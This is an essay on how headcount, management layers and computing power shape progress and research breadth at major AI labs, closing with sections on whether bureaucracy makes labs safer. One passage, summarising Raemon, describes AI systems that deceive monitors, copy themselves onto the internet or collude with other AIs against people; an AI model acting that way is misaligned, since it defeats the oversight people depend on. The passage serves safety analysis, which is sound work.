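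The recovery then seemed to collapse. Google planned to launch its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June 2026 but missed the date by months. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left for Anthropic. On August 5, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over. Dean left the same day to start a company, Discovery Loop, with three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

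Dean's explanation was more about Google's owners than its managers. He told the *New York Times* that outside a public company his team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. This fits Bernstein's finding that inventors were more likely to leave firms that went public. Alphabet became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply it with computing power, so it may still profit from exploratory research it no longer directs.

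Two days after the reshuffle, Kan and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's "odds of reaching SOTA [state of the art] again have dropped to zero". They blamed an "extremely bureaucratic, painfully slow, and strategically timid culture". Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Gemini at Google, called the article "such a superficial take" and praised his colleagues.

Much of the article's own evidence suggests an economic explanation instead. Google had agreed to sell large numbers of its AI chips to competitors. Anthropic alone was to get more than a fifth of the chips Google expected to ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. Kan and colleagues estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year in mid-2026, and they expected sales of chips and of other AI services to reach well over ten times that by the end of 2027. The comparison is uneven because it sets a forecast for one business against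 the current income of another. But executives who expect such returns could decide to sell the chips without any middle manager misleading or delaying them.

A struggle between Google Cloud, which sells computing power to outside customers, and Gemini may also have influenced the decision. Kan and colleagues think the head of Google Cloud won that struggle. This resembles the competition for internal funds that Seru described in conglomerates, except that Google's divisions compete for chips. The article does not describe the meetings in which Google's executives made these choices, so the role of internal politics remains a guess.

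### The forecast of Google's decline

Google skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro and announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that it matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of AI model tests, which put Google back among the top three labs. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its cheaper Flash range in more than seven months. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, also describes a long gap at the top of Google's range.

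Despite high test scores, it was unclear whether Google had caught up. *Gemini 4能追回多少？* (黄, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Argon did less well in real work and that some Google employees thought OpenAI and Anthropic were improving their best models faster. Google defended the model's performance, according to *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance* (Schoon, 2026).

Its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on a newer version of the index on October 28, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported. This was 82 days after Kan and colleagues put the chance at zero. The lead was only one or two points, and 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) adds that the model's hallucination rate had risen from 4% to 11%. Developers also found it two to four times slower.

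OpenAI and Anthropic soon moved ahead of Google again. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third, behind new models from both companies. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon but cost about 17% less per task.

The forecast was clearly wrong, but this does not show that the reshuffle fixed Google or that the people who left were unimportant. Hassabis was already praising the unreleased Gemini 4 in his note to staff on August 5. Argon appeared eight weeks later, so much of the work on it probably took place under the old leadership, and people who had since left may have contributed. Models that Google starts developing after August 2026 will be a better test of how much the departures hurt the company.

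Lambert admits he was tempted to think Google was doomed. In *RSI's human factors* (Lambert, 2026), he now concludes that an organisation can matter more than its best individuals. He is also fairly sure that the predictions of failure spurred the Gemini team to some of its best work. That may be true of the later models, but Argon came out less than two months after the predictions, so they had little time to affect it.

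Google's strongest models also reached a small group of users before the public. Argon went first to trusted cybersecurity specialists while Google took part in a voluntary US government process for new models. Outsiders may therefore mistake a late release for slow research when the company already has the model and is being careful with it.

### Infighting over Llama at Meta

At Meta, the trouble started inside the group that trained the models. Meta released Llama 4, the latest of its openly available models, in April 2025. In *The AI Attention War*, a ChinaTalk interview about AI companies, Lambert called the models solid but the launch a flop. Meta had advertised a high ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers, but it did not release the version that earned the ranking.

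Lambert blamed power struggles that stopped good researchers from working together effectively. He estimated that about 300 people trained models at OpenAI, while Meta "probably" had 1,000 with a lot of middle management. By these rough figures, Meta's group would have had about eleven times as many possible pairs of colleagues (499,500 against 44,850), but the figures don't separate the effect of the managers from the effect of the group's larger size.

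In the quarrels Lambert describes, researchers with big egos pushed for their own work to go into the model even when it was slightly below standard, so the conflict was not simply between researchers and managers. Some people blamed bonuses that rewarded middle managers for getting work into production, but Lambert thought this was too simple because the managers already earned a lot. Llama 4 also handled both images and text from the start, which gave the team more pieces to combine.

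Meta wasn't alone in this. Lambert had heard someone at a more effective organisation joke about paying people extra to stop pushing their work into the model. Giving a manager the authority to refuse weak contributions would cost less, so the story is a better argument for giving someone clear control over the final model than for having no managers.

The replacement effect does not explain Llama 4 well either. Meta had no large AI model sales to protect, and it let other companies download Llama for free. Its advertising business could also benefit from better AI. The people competing to get their work into Llama 4 were trying to build a leading model, so their trouble more likely came from how Meta was organised than from a lack of economic incentive.

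### Meta starts again

Meta responded by rebuilding its AI research almost completely. In the summer of 2025 it created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and offered very large pay packages to hire researchers from rival labs. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the new organisation, mainly in older research, product and infrastructure groups, but spared the new team developing its most capable models.

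Wang told employees in an internal memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, and that each person would have more responsibility. The first claim is right to some extent, because the number of pairs of people who might need to talk falls faster than headcount. Cutting an organisation from 3,000 people to 2,400, for example, reduces headcount by 20% but removes about 36% of the possible pairs. But decisions get faster only if the people who left had been taking part in them, and a researcher who spent all day improving a data set may not have slowed anyone down.

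Meta's results improved. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a new model on October 12, fourteen months after what the company calls a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Meta claimed leading results on tests of personal and professional tasks, and independent tests partly support this. On a test of office work later that month, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 1,659 Elo points and Gemini 4 Carbon 1,609. A 50-point lead normally means winning about 57% of comparisons. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than both.

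Kan and colleagues predicted in July that Meta would probably overtake Google by the end of 2026. By mid-November Meta had not done so on the overall index, where only OpenAI and Anthropic had a model ahead of Google's, but it had recovered enough to compete with the leaders on some tasks.

Lambert judged in December that Meta had been right to scrap the Llama organisation. This is plausible, since an organisation full of established rivalries may be harder to repair than to replace. But replacing it also has drawbacks that model rankings don't measure. For example, a lab that uses money to recruit people quickly may also lose them quickly. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch decided to leave in September, after delaying his departure until the Muse models launched.

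Elsewhere in the company, the drive towards AI caused considerable unrest. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, argues that Meta's leaders seriously damaged a strong engineering culture within a few weeks, partly by forcing engineers to label data for AI models. He mainly describes ordinary software engineers, so his account is compatible with the progress of the company's AI lab.

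Meta began to restore some of the management it had removed. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reported in September 2026 that, after a year of telling managers to write code, the company had asked some engineers in an important AI division whether they wanted to lead teams again. The flatter structure may have helped Meta rebuild and then become harder to run, or it may never have worked well. Either way, the Muse models are not straightforward evidence for having fewer managers, because Meta was still launching them while it rebuilt its management.

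### Money, computing power and talent

Meta changed its leaders, researchers, pay, methods and computing power in little more than a year. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. Meta says the full version can handle unfamiliar tasks because its base models (the models produced by pretraining) are larger and stronger. Larger models need more computing power to train, so the new structure deserves credit only to the extent that the new team gets more out of the same computing power than the old one did.

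Google also expected its capital spending to reach as much as $205 billion in 2026, according to *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职* (李, 2026), though part of that paid for the cloud services it sells to others. Few companies could have paid for several years of catching up. A smaller lab that made the same organisational mistakes might have run out of money before it could find out whether a merger or a new leader would help.

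But money cannot be the whole explanation, because both companies had plenty of it when they fell behind. Lambert calls computing power the largest factor in a training project's success, yet he describes Meta's organisation as failing to use its resources. Google's resources did not prevent Bard's poor start or the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro. It seems likely that a lab needs a minimum amount of computing power to compete, and that its organisation then affects how well it uses that power.

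The two companies also failed in different ways. Google's executives held back a chatbot the company already had, probably to protect its search business and reputation. Meta's executives wanted a leading model and had the means to train one, but too many people had a say in what went into it. Removing a management layer would not have changed the Google executives' reasons for waiting. At Meta, it could have helped if the managers in that layer were forcing their teams' work into the model, but it could also have removed someone able to keep that work out.

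## AI labs that began small: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek began without the long hierarchies and very profitable businesses that Google and Meta already had when they set out to build frontier models. If growth itself slows a lab, the effect should be easier to see in these four companies, especially in OpenAI and Anthropic, which have added thousands of people in a few years.

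### How fast they grew

Altman recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* that OpenAI in 2016 was about 14 people looking at whiteboards, with strong convictions but no real plan. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that during 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 people to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300.

The best recent figure for Anthropic's headcount is about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes this figure from the registration statement that Anthropic filed with American securities regulators in October, before a planned share sale.

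| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| May 2024 | about 1,000 | |
| End of 2024 | | about 940 |
| June 2025 | about 3,000 | |
| End of 2025 | | 2,300 |
| February–March 2026 | about 4,500 | 2,500 |
| September 2026 | | about 5,300 |

At least 3,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or 57%, had therefore been there for less than nine months. OpenAI's latest headcount is less certain. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) gives about 4,500 for March 2026 and a target of about 8,000 by the end of the year. An organisation chart that The Information updated in July still showed about 4,500, so either hiring had barely begun or the figure was out of date.

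A lab that grew from 300 people to 5,300 would go from three management layers to five if each manager had seven direct reports. With 12 direct reports per manager, the current American average, it would need only four. Neither lab publishes its number of layers.

### OpenAI

Soon after ChatGPT's release, current and former employees credited much of OpenAI's success to a flat structure. An early profile in The Information described technical teams with relatively few managers, and leaders who got researchers and software engineers to work well together. Altman said he could retire to a beach without harming the company, but that it would be in very bad shape if certain technical people did the same.

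*Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an essay by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, while the staff tripled. By the time he left, he was among the 30% longest-serving employees. French-Owen compared the early company to Los Alamos and said its scientists happened to produce a hugely popular app. Most ideas for better models began as small experiments and went into a bigger training run if they looked promising. The company's code mixed software that Google veterans had built for enormous scale with throwaway work by people fresh from their PhDs, and nobody enforced a common style.

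French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI's fast growth broke its communication, reporting lines and hiring. Yet the company could still move quickly. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) mentions a seven-week sprint that produced Codex, the company's coding agent. French-Owen said there was no drama behind his departure, which makes his account more useful than one from somebody with a grievance.

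OpenAI described itself in similar terms when it had about 4,500 people. Sulman Choudhry, the head of engineering for ChatGPT, told Ojstersek (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Engineering Culture*, that about 80% of ideas come from the bottom up, usually as prototypes rather than written proposals. Three to five teams worked on the first version of Codex in parallel before OpenAI combined them. Each project has one person with full authority over it. Nobody used that kind of authority at Spotify when Raemon and a colleague built duplicate tools for a year.

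Choudhry also said his teams have about one product manager for every 30 engineers, compared with one for every eight at a typical company. Product managers help decide what a product should do, but engineers usually don't report to them, so having few of them does not mean having few management layers. The 80% figure refers to where ideas start. An engineer can build a prototype of a new ChatGPT feature in a few days, but a new kind of model needs a lot of computing power, which senior executives control.

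The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article based on accounts from ten current and former employees, reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". In the months before February 2026, people who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to find out whether their ideas worked. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video models also felt neglected.

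A lab can waste computing power by spreading it across too many projects. Suppose 20 projects each need 100 chips for a month to get a clear answer, and the lab can spare 1,000 chips. If every project gets 50, the lab uses all its chips and learns very little, but if it picks ten projects and gives each 100, it gets ten answers. Exploration at this scale requires someone to turn projects down, and the people turned down will probably complain of politics whether or not the choice was fair.

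The best-known complaint came from Jerry Tworek, who led the work on OpenAI's reasoning models. He belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He left in January 2026, saying that some research he wanted to try was "hard to do at OpenAI". He was most interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that leaders rejected his requests for more staff and computing power, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising.

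Tworek, a vice-president, took his case to the chief scientist, who understood it and said no, perhaps correctly. No middle manager was involved. If there was a problem, it was centralisation, because Tworek had nobody else to ask, whereas a founder turned down by one investor can try another.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research. He said this research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both sides could be right. For example, if 60% of the computing power goes to long-term research and 90% of that goes to language models, all other long-term research gets 6% of the company's total.

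The replacement effect does not explain this well. In its simple form, it implies that a firm will explore more when a rival threatens its profits, but OpenAI concentrated on ChatGPT when Google and Anthropic threatened it in 2025. Cohen and Klepper's argument about savings that grow with sales fits better. ChatGPT had 800 million users, so an improvement worth $1 a year to each would be worth $800 million a year, while a new kind of model had no users yet.

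OpenAI narrowed its work further in 2026. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 senior leaders who left between April and July, as the company cut back or closed projects in video generation, hardware and AI for science. OpenAI also hired executives from Google Cloud, Meta and ServiceNow. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, links these hires mainly to a push to sell to large companies.

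By mid-August OpenAI had reorganised nearly six times that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026). 龙, in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, puts the number at nearly five, although both summarise the same Financial Times report. An insider described executives competing for Altman's attention. Several executives had moved into new or vaguely defined jobs before they left. OpenAI replied that it operates at an unusual pace and is not afraid to change its structure, and said the departures were part of streamlining before a share listing.

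All this politics was among the company's top executives. In July, The Information's chart showed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, spending most of his time writing code. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report in The Verge that he was running the company day to day by late August. Removing middle managers would not have settled a contest among the executives above them. At Nokia, constant reorganisation made managers more afraid to report bad news. It could do the same at OpenAI, though nobody has published evidence that it has.

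### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, manages only his chief of staff, and every other senior leader reports to his sister Daniela Amodei, the president (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*). The average chief executive has about ten direct reports, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia has about 60. Dario Amodei calls his arrangement "incredibly freeing". It shifts management work to his sister rather than reducing it, and it would be hard to copy without two founders who trust each other as much. Eric Y. Lee, a management professor at Texas A&M University, told Fore that the arrangement can probably work at Anthropic because its top team covers fewer roles and areas of expertise than Nvidia's. That may become less true as the company grows.

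Amodei uses much of the time he saves to talk to his staff. He says he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). He can no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision, so he tries to keep everyone working towards the same thing. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, working from a document of three or four pages. He also answers employees' questions in writing during the week.

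These talks let Amodei's views reach thousands of people without passing through several managers. They are less useful for getting information to him. An engineer whose project is a year late could tell him so in a written question, but at Nokia, even managers with direct access to top executives kept quiet. Whether Anthropic's staff would speak up depends on what happens to those who do. Amodei says he is candid with them about problems inside the company, which should help.

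Anthropic also separates inventing products from running them. Its Labs group, which co-founder Benjamin Mann heads according to Contrary Research, builds experimental products in small teams. The Product group develops the successful ones for large numbers of customers. In January 2026 Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who had been Anthropic's chief product officer, moved to Labs, and Ami Vora, a former Meta executive, took over Product. Anthropic had already hired its chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, from the payments company Stripe. This structure lets Anthropic hire people who know how to run large operations without putting them in charge of every experiment, much as Holmström recommended.

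The fullest outside account of how Anthropic works is *The Anthropic Hive Mind* by Steve Yegge, a programmer who used to work at Amazon and Google. Over four months, he talked to nearly 40 Anthropic employees, from founders to salespeople. Many described a hive mind that runs on "vibes". People build whatever they think is promising, colleagues try it, and the good ideas attract more people. Yegge heard that the company plans no more than 90 days ahead, and that it launched Cowork, a tool for office work, ten days after somebody had the idea.

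Yegge thinks this works because Anthropic has more work than people. He contrasts it with Google in 2011, when Larry Page returned as chief executive and cut projects but kept every engineer. Yegge estimates that this removed at least half the work, and says engineers then began to fight over the rest. A friend at Amazon told him this never happened there because everyone always had slightly too much to do.

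If Yegge is right, a firm can grow without becoming political as long as its opportunities grow faster than its staff. In Bahcall's theory, by contrast, size itself eventually gives employees a reason to play politics. But even when there is enough work, people may compete for other resources. OpenAI's researchers had plenty of ideas and still ended up competing for computing power. One person told the Financial Times that research outside OpenAI's central teams "becomes increasingly political". Anthropic could have the same problem, however much work it has.

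Yegge describes his essay as hunches, and it should be read with some caution. The people he met were mostly delighted with their employer and, as he points out, expected to become very rich if they kept quiet. He also wrote it in early 2026, when Anthropic had less than half the staff it had by September.

His description also contains the kind of hidden structure that Freeman found in groups without formal leaders. Yegge says there is no central decision-making authority, but certain people keep the hive stable and anyone who upsets it drifts to the edges, "and maybe beyond". A long-serving employee called taking part "the death of the ego". In *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling*, rlsutter replied that this model "reliably breaks" because it ignores the psychology of the people in it. Yegge also suspects there may be a limit to how large the hive can get.

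Lambert attributes much of Anthropic's success to a stable structure and to Amodei's conviction that coding models were worth scaling up. He also thinks it is "not crazy" to call the company a cult, and that its strong beliefs impair its analysis of the technology. Shared beliefs probably help thousands of new employees work on the same plan. They could also make it harder to argue that the plan is wrong, which would narrow the research even if there were no layers of management.

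Anthropic's plan to list its shares adds another risk, because Bernstein found that patents got worse after firms went public. But its founders will have unusual protection from other shareholders. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board.

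### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its job advertisements promised a flat organisation in which everyone, including leaders, would do hands-on work. The company's early results were impressive, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model led Artificial Analysis' combined index of AI tests.

xAI did not keep its lead. By February 2026, half of its 12 founders had left, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX had absorbed the lab. Lambert uses xAI as a warning to companies that hope to rebuild as Meta did. He thinks one too many rounds of turnover without a plan can stifle an organisation.

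A shortage of computing power is unlikely to explain this, because SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic's payments could reach $3.1 billion a month (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). SpaceX may not be able to use the chips as well as Anthropic can, or it may earn more by renting them out, as Google does.

The case suggests that having few layers of management is not enough to keep a lab inventive. It does not prove that the flat structure caused the trouble, since people could have left a lab with any structure because of Musk's demands on his staff or better offers elsewhere. But departures may hurt a flat lab more, because when a team has few managers and few written procedures, much of what it knows about training a model leaves with the people who did it.

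### DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and reportedly had only about 200 employees when its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained his approach to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024. He thought innovation needed as little management as possible. Researchers chose their own problems, could use the company's chips without asking for approval, and could bring in any colleague who was interested. Once an idea looked promising, the company's leaders gave it resources. One young researcher's idea for reducing the memory a model needs became a team project this way, and the team took months to get it working.

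This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's system of credits. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, DeepSeek required central approval for large experiments and no approval for small ones, which is sensible when a failed small experiment costs little. But free access to the chips is easier to maintain with 200 people than with 5,000. If the staff grew 25-fold and the computing power only tenfold, each person would have 40% as much computing power as before, and somebody would have to start refusing requests.

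Lambert suspects that better organisation is one reason the leading Chinese labs keep up with American ones with far fewer resources. He means a structure, flat or not, that makes good use of talent and computing power.

The Chinese labs' progress has other possible explanations besides their organisation. A lab that follows can skip experiments that the leaders have already shown to be dead ends. It can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training its own model on their answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of this in February 2026. Its share filing later said that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. The filing does not name the companies responsible.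 If copying explains part of the Chinese labs' progress, their organisation explains less of it.

### Have the labs that grew most slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have not obviously slowed down. During its departures and reorganisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and announced a stronger model, Astra, in September. By mid-November, only these two companies had models ahead of Google's best on Artificial Analysis' index. Both had many times as many staff as in 2023.

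Anthropic had a weak summer. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who had written about immoral mazes, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its models lost ground in practical quality during the third quarter, that people disliked three successive versions of its Opus model, and that revenue growth fell to about 45% over the three months. The staff had roughly doubled since February, but the slump is weak evidence that growth harmed the company. Anthropic was back ahead of Google by November without returning to its earlier size. Models also take months to develop, so many of the decisions behind the disappointing ones probably came before most of the new employees arrived.

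Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to EconoTimes, close to the $7.2 million that Fried gives for Nvidia. Revenue per employee is a poor measure of inventiveness, because much of the revenue comes from models the company designed when it was smaller. It also depends on computing power. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and $3.2 billion on personnel.

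Success also leads to hiring, so the fastest-growing labs would tend to have good models even if every new employee slowed the others down a little. The fairest comparison would hold computing power constant and measure how much each lab's models improve as its staff grows, but none of the labs publishes the figures needed to do this.

AI makes the comparison even harder because it now does much of the work. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that coding had changed enormously within a year, and that software engineers are all becoming "higher-level managers" who supply vision, judgement and feedback. If growth made each engineer 30% less effective while AI tripled what an engineer could do, output per engineer would still be 2.1 times what it was (0.7 × 3). The lab would look faster than ever, and the loss from growth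 would be easy to miss.

Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of a lab's size. If each of 5,000 employees directs ten AI agents, the lab has 50,000 agents whose work somebody has to assign, check and combine. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and Mowshowitz reads its filing as meaning that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Lambert thinks fitting agents into research at scale may prove harder than organising the people. He can imagine a lab's spending on agents rising rapidly while its models improve only steadily or by less and less. He does not expect this, because he thinks AI will also make models much cheaper to build and run.

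### Is the range of research getting narrower?

A lab can improve its main models quickly while neglecting its other research. The evidence that OpenAI has done this is much stronger than the evidence that it has slowed down. The company cut back projects in several fields, researchers outside language models struggled to get computing power, and a senior scientist left as a result. Chen may well be right that OpenAI has hundreds of projects, but he did not say how many depart from the current approach.

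It is harder to say that Anthropic narrowed its research, because the company has concentrated on language models, and especially on coding, for much of its history. It grew faster than OpenAI with fewer public disputes about research freedom, perhaps because people who wanted to work on something else never joined.

Researchers who leave to start companies provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, resigned in September 2024 on the same day as Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). They later founded Thinking Machines Lab together. Tworek started Core Automation soon after he left. Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to found Discovery Loop.

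Some of these companies are better evidence than others. Anthropic built the same broad kind of model as OpenAI, so its founding reflects a disagreement about how to develop AI more than a lack of room for unusual research. Tworek's case is the clearest because he named the kind of research he wanted to do, asked OpenAI for the means, and left when it refused. Investors have also offered famous researchers enormous sums, and some of them would have left for the money or the independence even if their employer had approved every project. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026, which he probably would not have done if he had found good research impossible there.

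AI research as a whole could stay broad even if each large lab narrows its own. When the firms Bernstein studied went public, inventors left and the firms bought new technology from others. The conglomerates Seru studied formed more alliances with outside companies. AI research could divide in the same way, with large labs improving language models and start-ups trying the alternatives. But testing a new approach may require thousands of chips. Discovery Loop, for example, gets its computing power from Alphabet, the company its founders recently left.

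## Does bureaucracy make AI labs safer or less safe?

If growth makes a lab slower to release models, it may also make the lab safer. Some people who worry about AI expect growth to make labs less safe, because they think large organisations stop hearing bad news and lose the ability to change course. Others think that only written procedures, and reviewers with the power to refuse, can restrain a company that earns money by going ahead. Lambert thinks the main danger is how badly a lab's people want to win.

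### What a lab needs before it can pause

*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (Raemon, 2023) discusses a plan that some AI safety researchers favoured at the time. A lab would build a weak AI system and use it to work out how to control a stronger one. It would then make its systems more powerful step by step, using the best control methods found so far. In one version, some AI systems would do the research while others watched them for signs of deception.

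Raemon sets aside whether this can work technically and focuses on a step that people usually leave unstated: the lab must use its safety methods every time and stop if the next system would be too dangerous. Before each increase in power, someone must see it as part of their job to ask whether the new system might, for example, copy itself onto the internet or work with other AI systems against people. An indefinite pause must be a real possibility each time, and everyone with influence must be ready to stop, including engineers who could take their knowledge to another company.

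Raemon thinks all of this is difficult, especially in a large company. Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who doubt the danger will get around the procedures or follow them only on paper. Some have reason to be cynical, because many security procedures are just for show. The warning signs may be subtle, and people are slow to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan.

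A pause also leaves many people with nothing to do. If their manager lets them choose their own tasks, they may go on making the system more powerful. If the manager finds work for them, the manager has less time to think about the dangerous system. Employees who have never heard a plan for a pause may worry about their jobs and resist preparing for one. Others may leave for a less careful competitor. Product teams that never agreed to the plan may keep working.

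A failure at any one of these points can defeat the plan. Suppose a lab must succeed at five things, such as noticing the danger and keeping its researchers, and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 33% chance of succeeding at all five (0.8⁵). If its chance at each were 95%, its overall chance would be about 77%.

Raemon looked at hospitals to see how long an organisation takes to become more reliable. Some hospitals set out in 2007 to reduce fatal errors. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported far fewer serious safety events after eight years of changes to its management and culture. Raemon does not know exactly what the system counted and is unsure whether to believe such reports. Even if the improvement was real, hospitals had an easier task than AI labs, because their staff can see when a patient dies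 and all want to prevent it. A lab that started in 2023 and took eight years would finish in 2031.

Raemon thinks biology laboratories may be a better comparison. Those that do more dangerous experiments must meet stricter standards, which slow them down. A former laboratory worker told him that staff generally do as little for safety as they can get away with, while leaders argue that their laboratory belongs in the least demanding category. Raemon still thought that AI labs were far less careful than biology laboratories in 2023.

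He advises founders to stay small until they have a good culture and a plan for preserving it as they hire. He says large labs should make reliability one of their top three priorities and put someone in charge of it who has the chief executive's clear support. Managers with less power, he says, can still improve communication between departments and between layers of management. This fits a worry in his earlier essay that senior managers know only what the layer below reports.

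Raemon admits that he may not be able to argue persuasively for the "top three" ranking, which comes from a decade of trying to change how groups work, not from a comparison of labs. Staying small also has drawbacks. If only the careful labs do so, careless ones will train the most capable models. And a small lab with only a few months' money left may find it harder to pause than a large one.

### How NASA approved the Challenger launch

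The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why NASA had gone ahead with the launch. She concluded that managers had largely followed safety rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule.

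Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design was not supposed to allow any, but they studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged seals, NASA and its contractor treated this as normal too. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". Each decision looked reasonable compared with the previous one, but together they moved NASA far from its original standard.

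The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would stiffen the seals. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that the data were inconclusive, since hot gas had also got past the seals on a warm day. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves and withdrew the recommendation. The senior officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

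This supports Raemon's fear that warnings do not reach the top and that people follow only the letter of safety rules. But it does not show that fewer rules would have helped. People at NASA were expected to support their claims with numbers, and the engineers had mostly a well-founded suspicion, so those who wanted to stop the launch had to prove that it was dangerous. The same procedure could have prevented the launch if those in favor had been required to prove that it was safe.

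Past success also made the risk look smaller than it was. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.96²⁴). A lab that has released two dozen models without a catastrophe has similarly weak evidence that its next model is safe, and that model will usually be more powerful.

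### Organisations that rarely fail

People who favour formal procedure can point to high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous, complex work with very few serious failures. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity suppliers. On a carrier, jets take off and land near fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and changes every few years.

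The researchers found that in ordinary conditions, carrier crews relied on rank and on detailed procedures that they practised constantly. When flying became intense, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger on deck could stop a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called this "deference to expertise". Such an organisation is highly formalised but does not reserve the power to stop operations for people at the top.

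Aircraft carriers also show that an organisation with many new people can be reliable if it trains them well. This matters to Anthropic, where most employees are recent hires. When people have not had time to learn from one another, they can learn from written procedures who decides and how to object. Procedures that help people in this way are more likely to work than ones that only police them.

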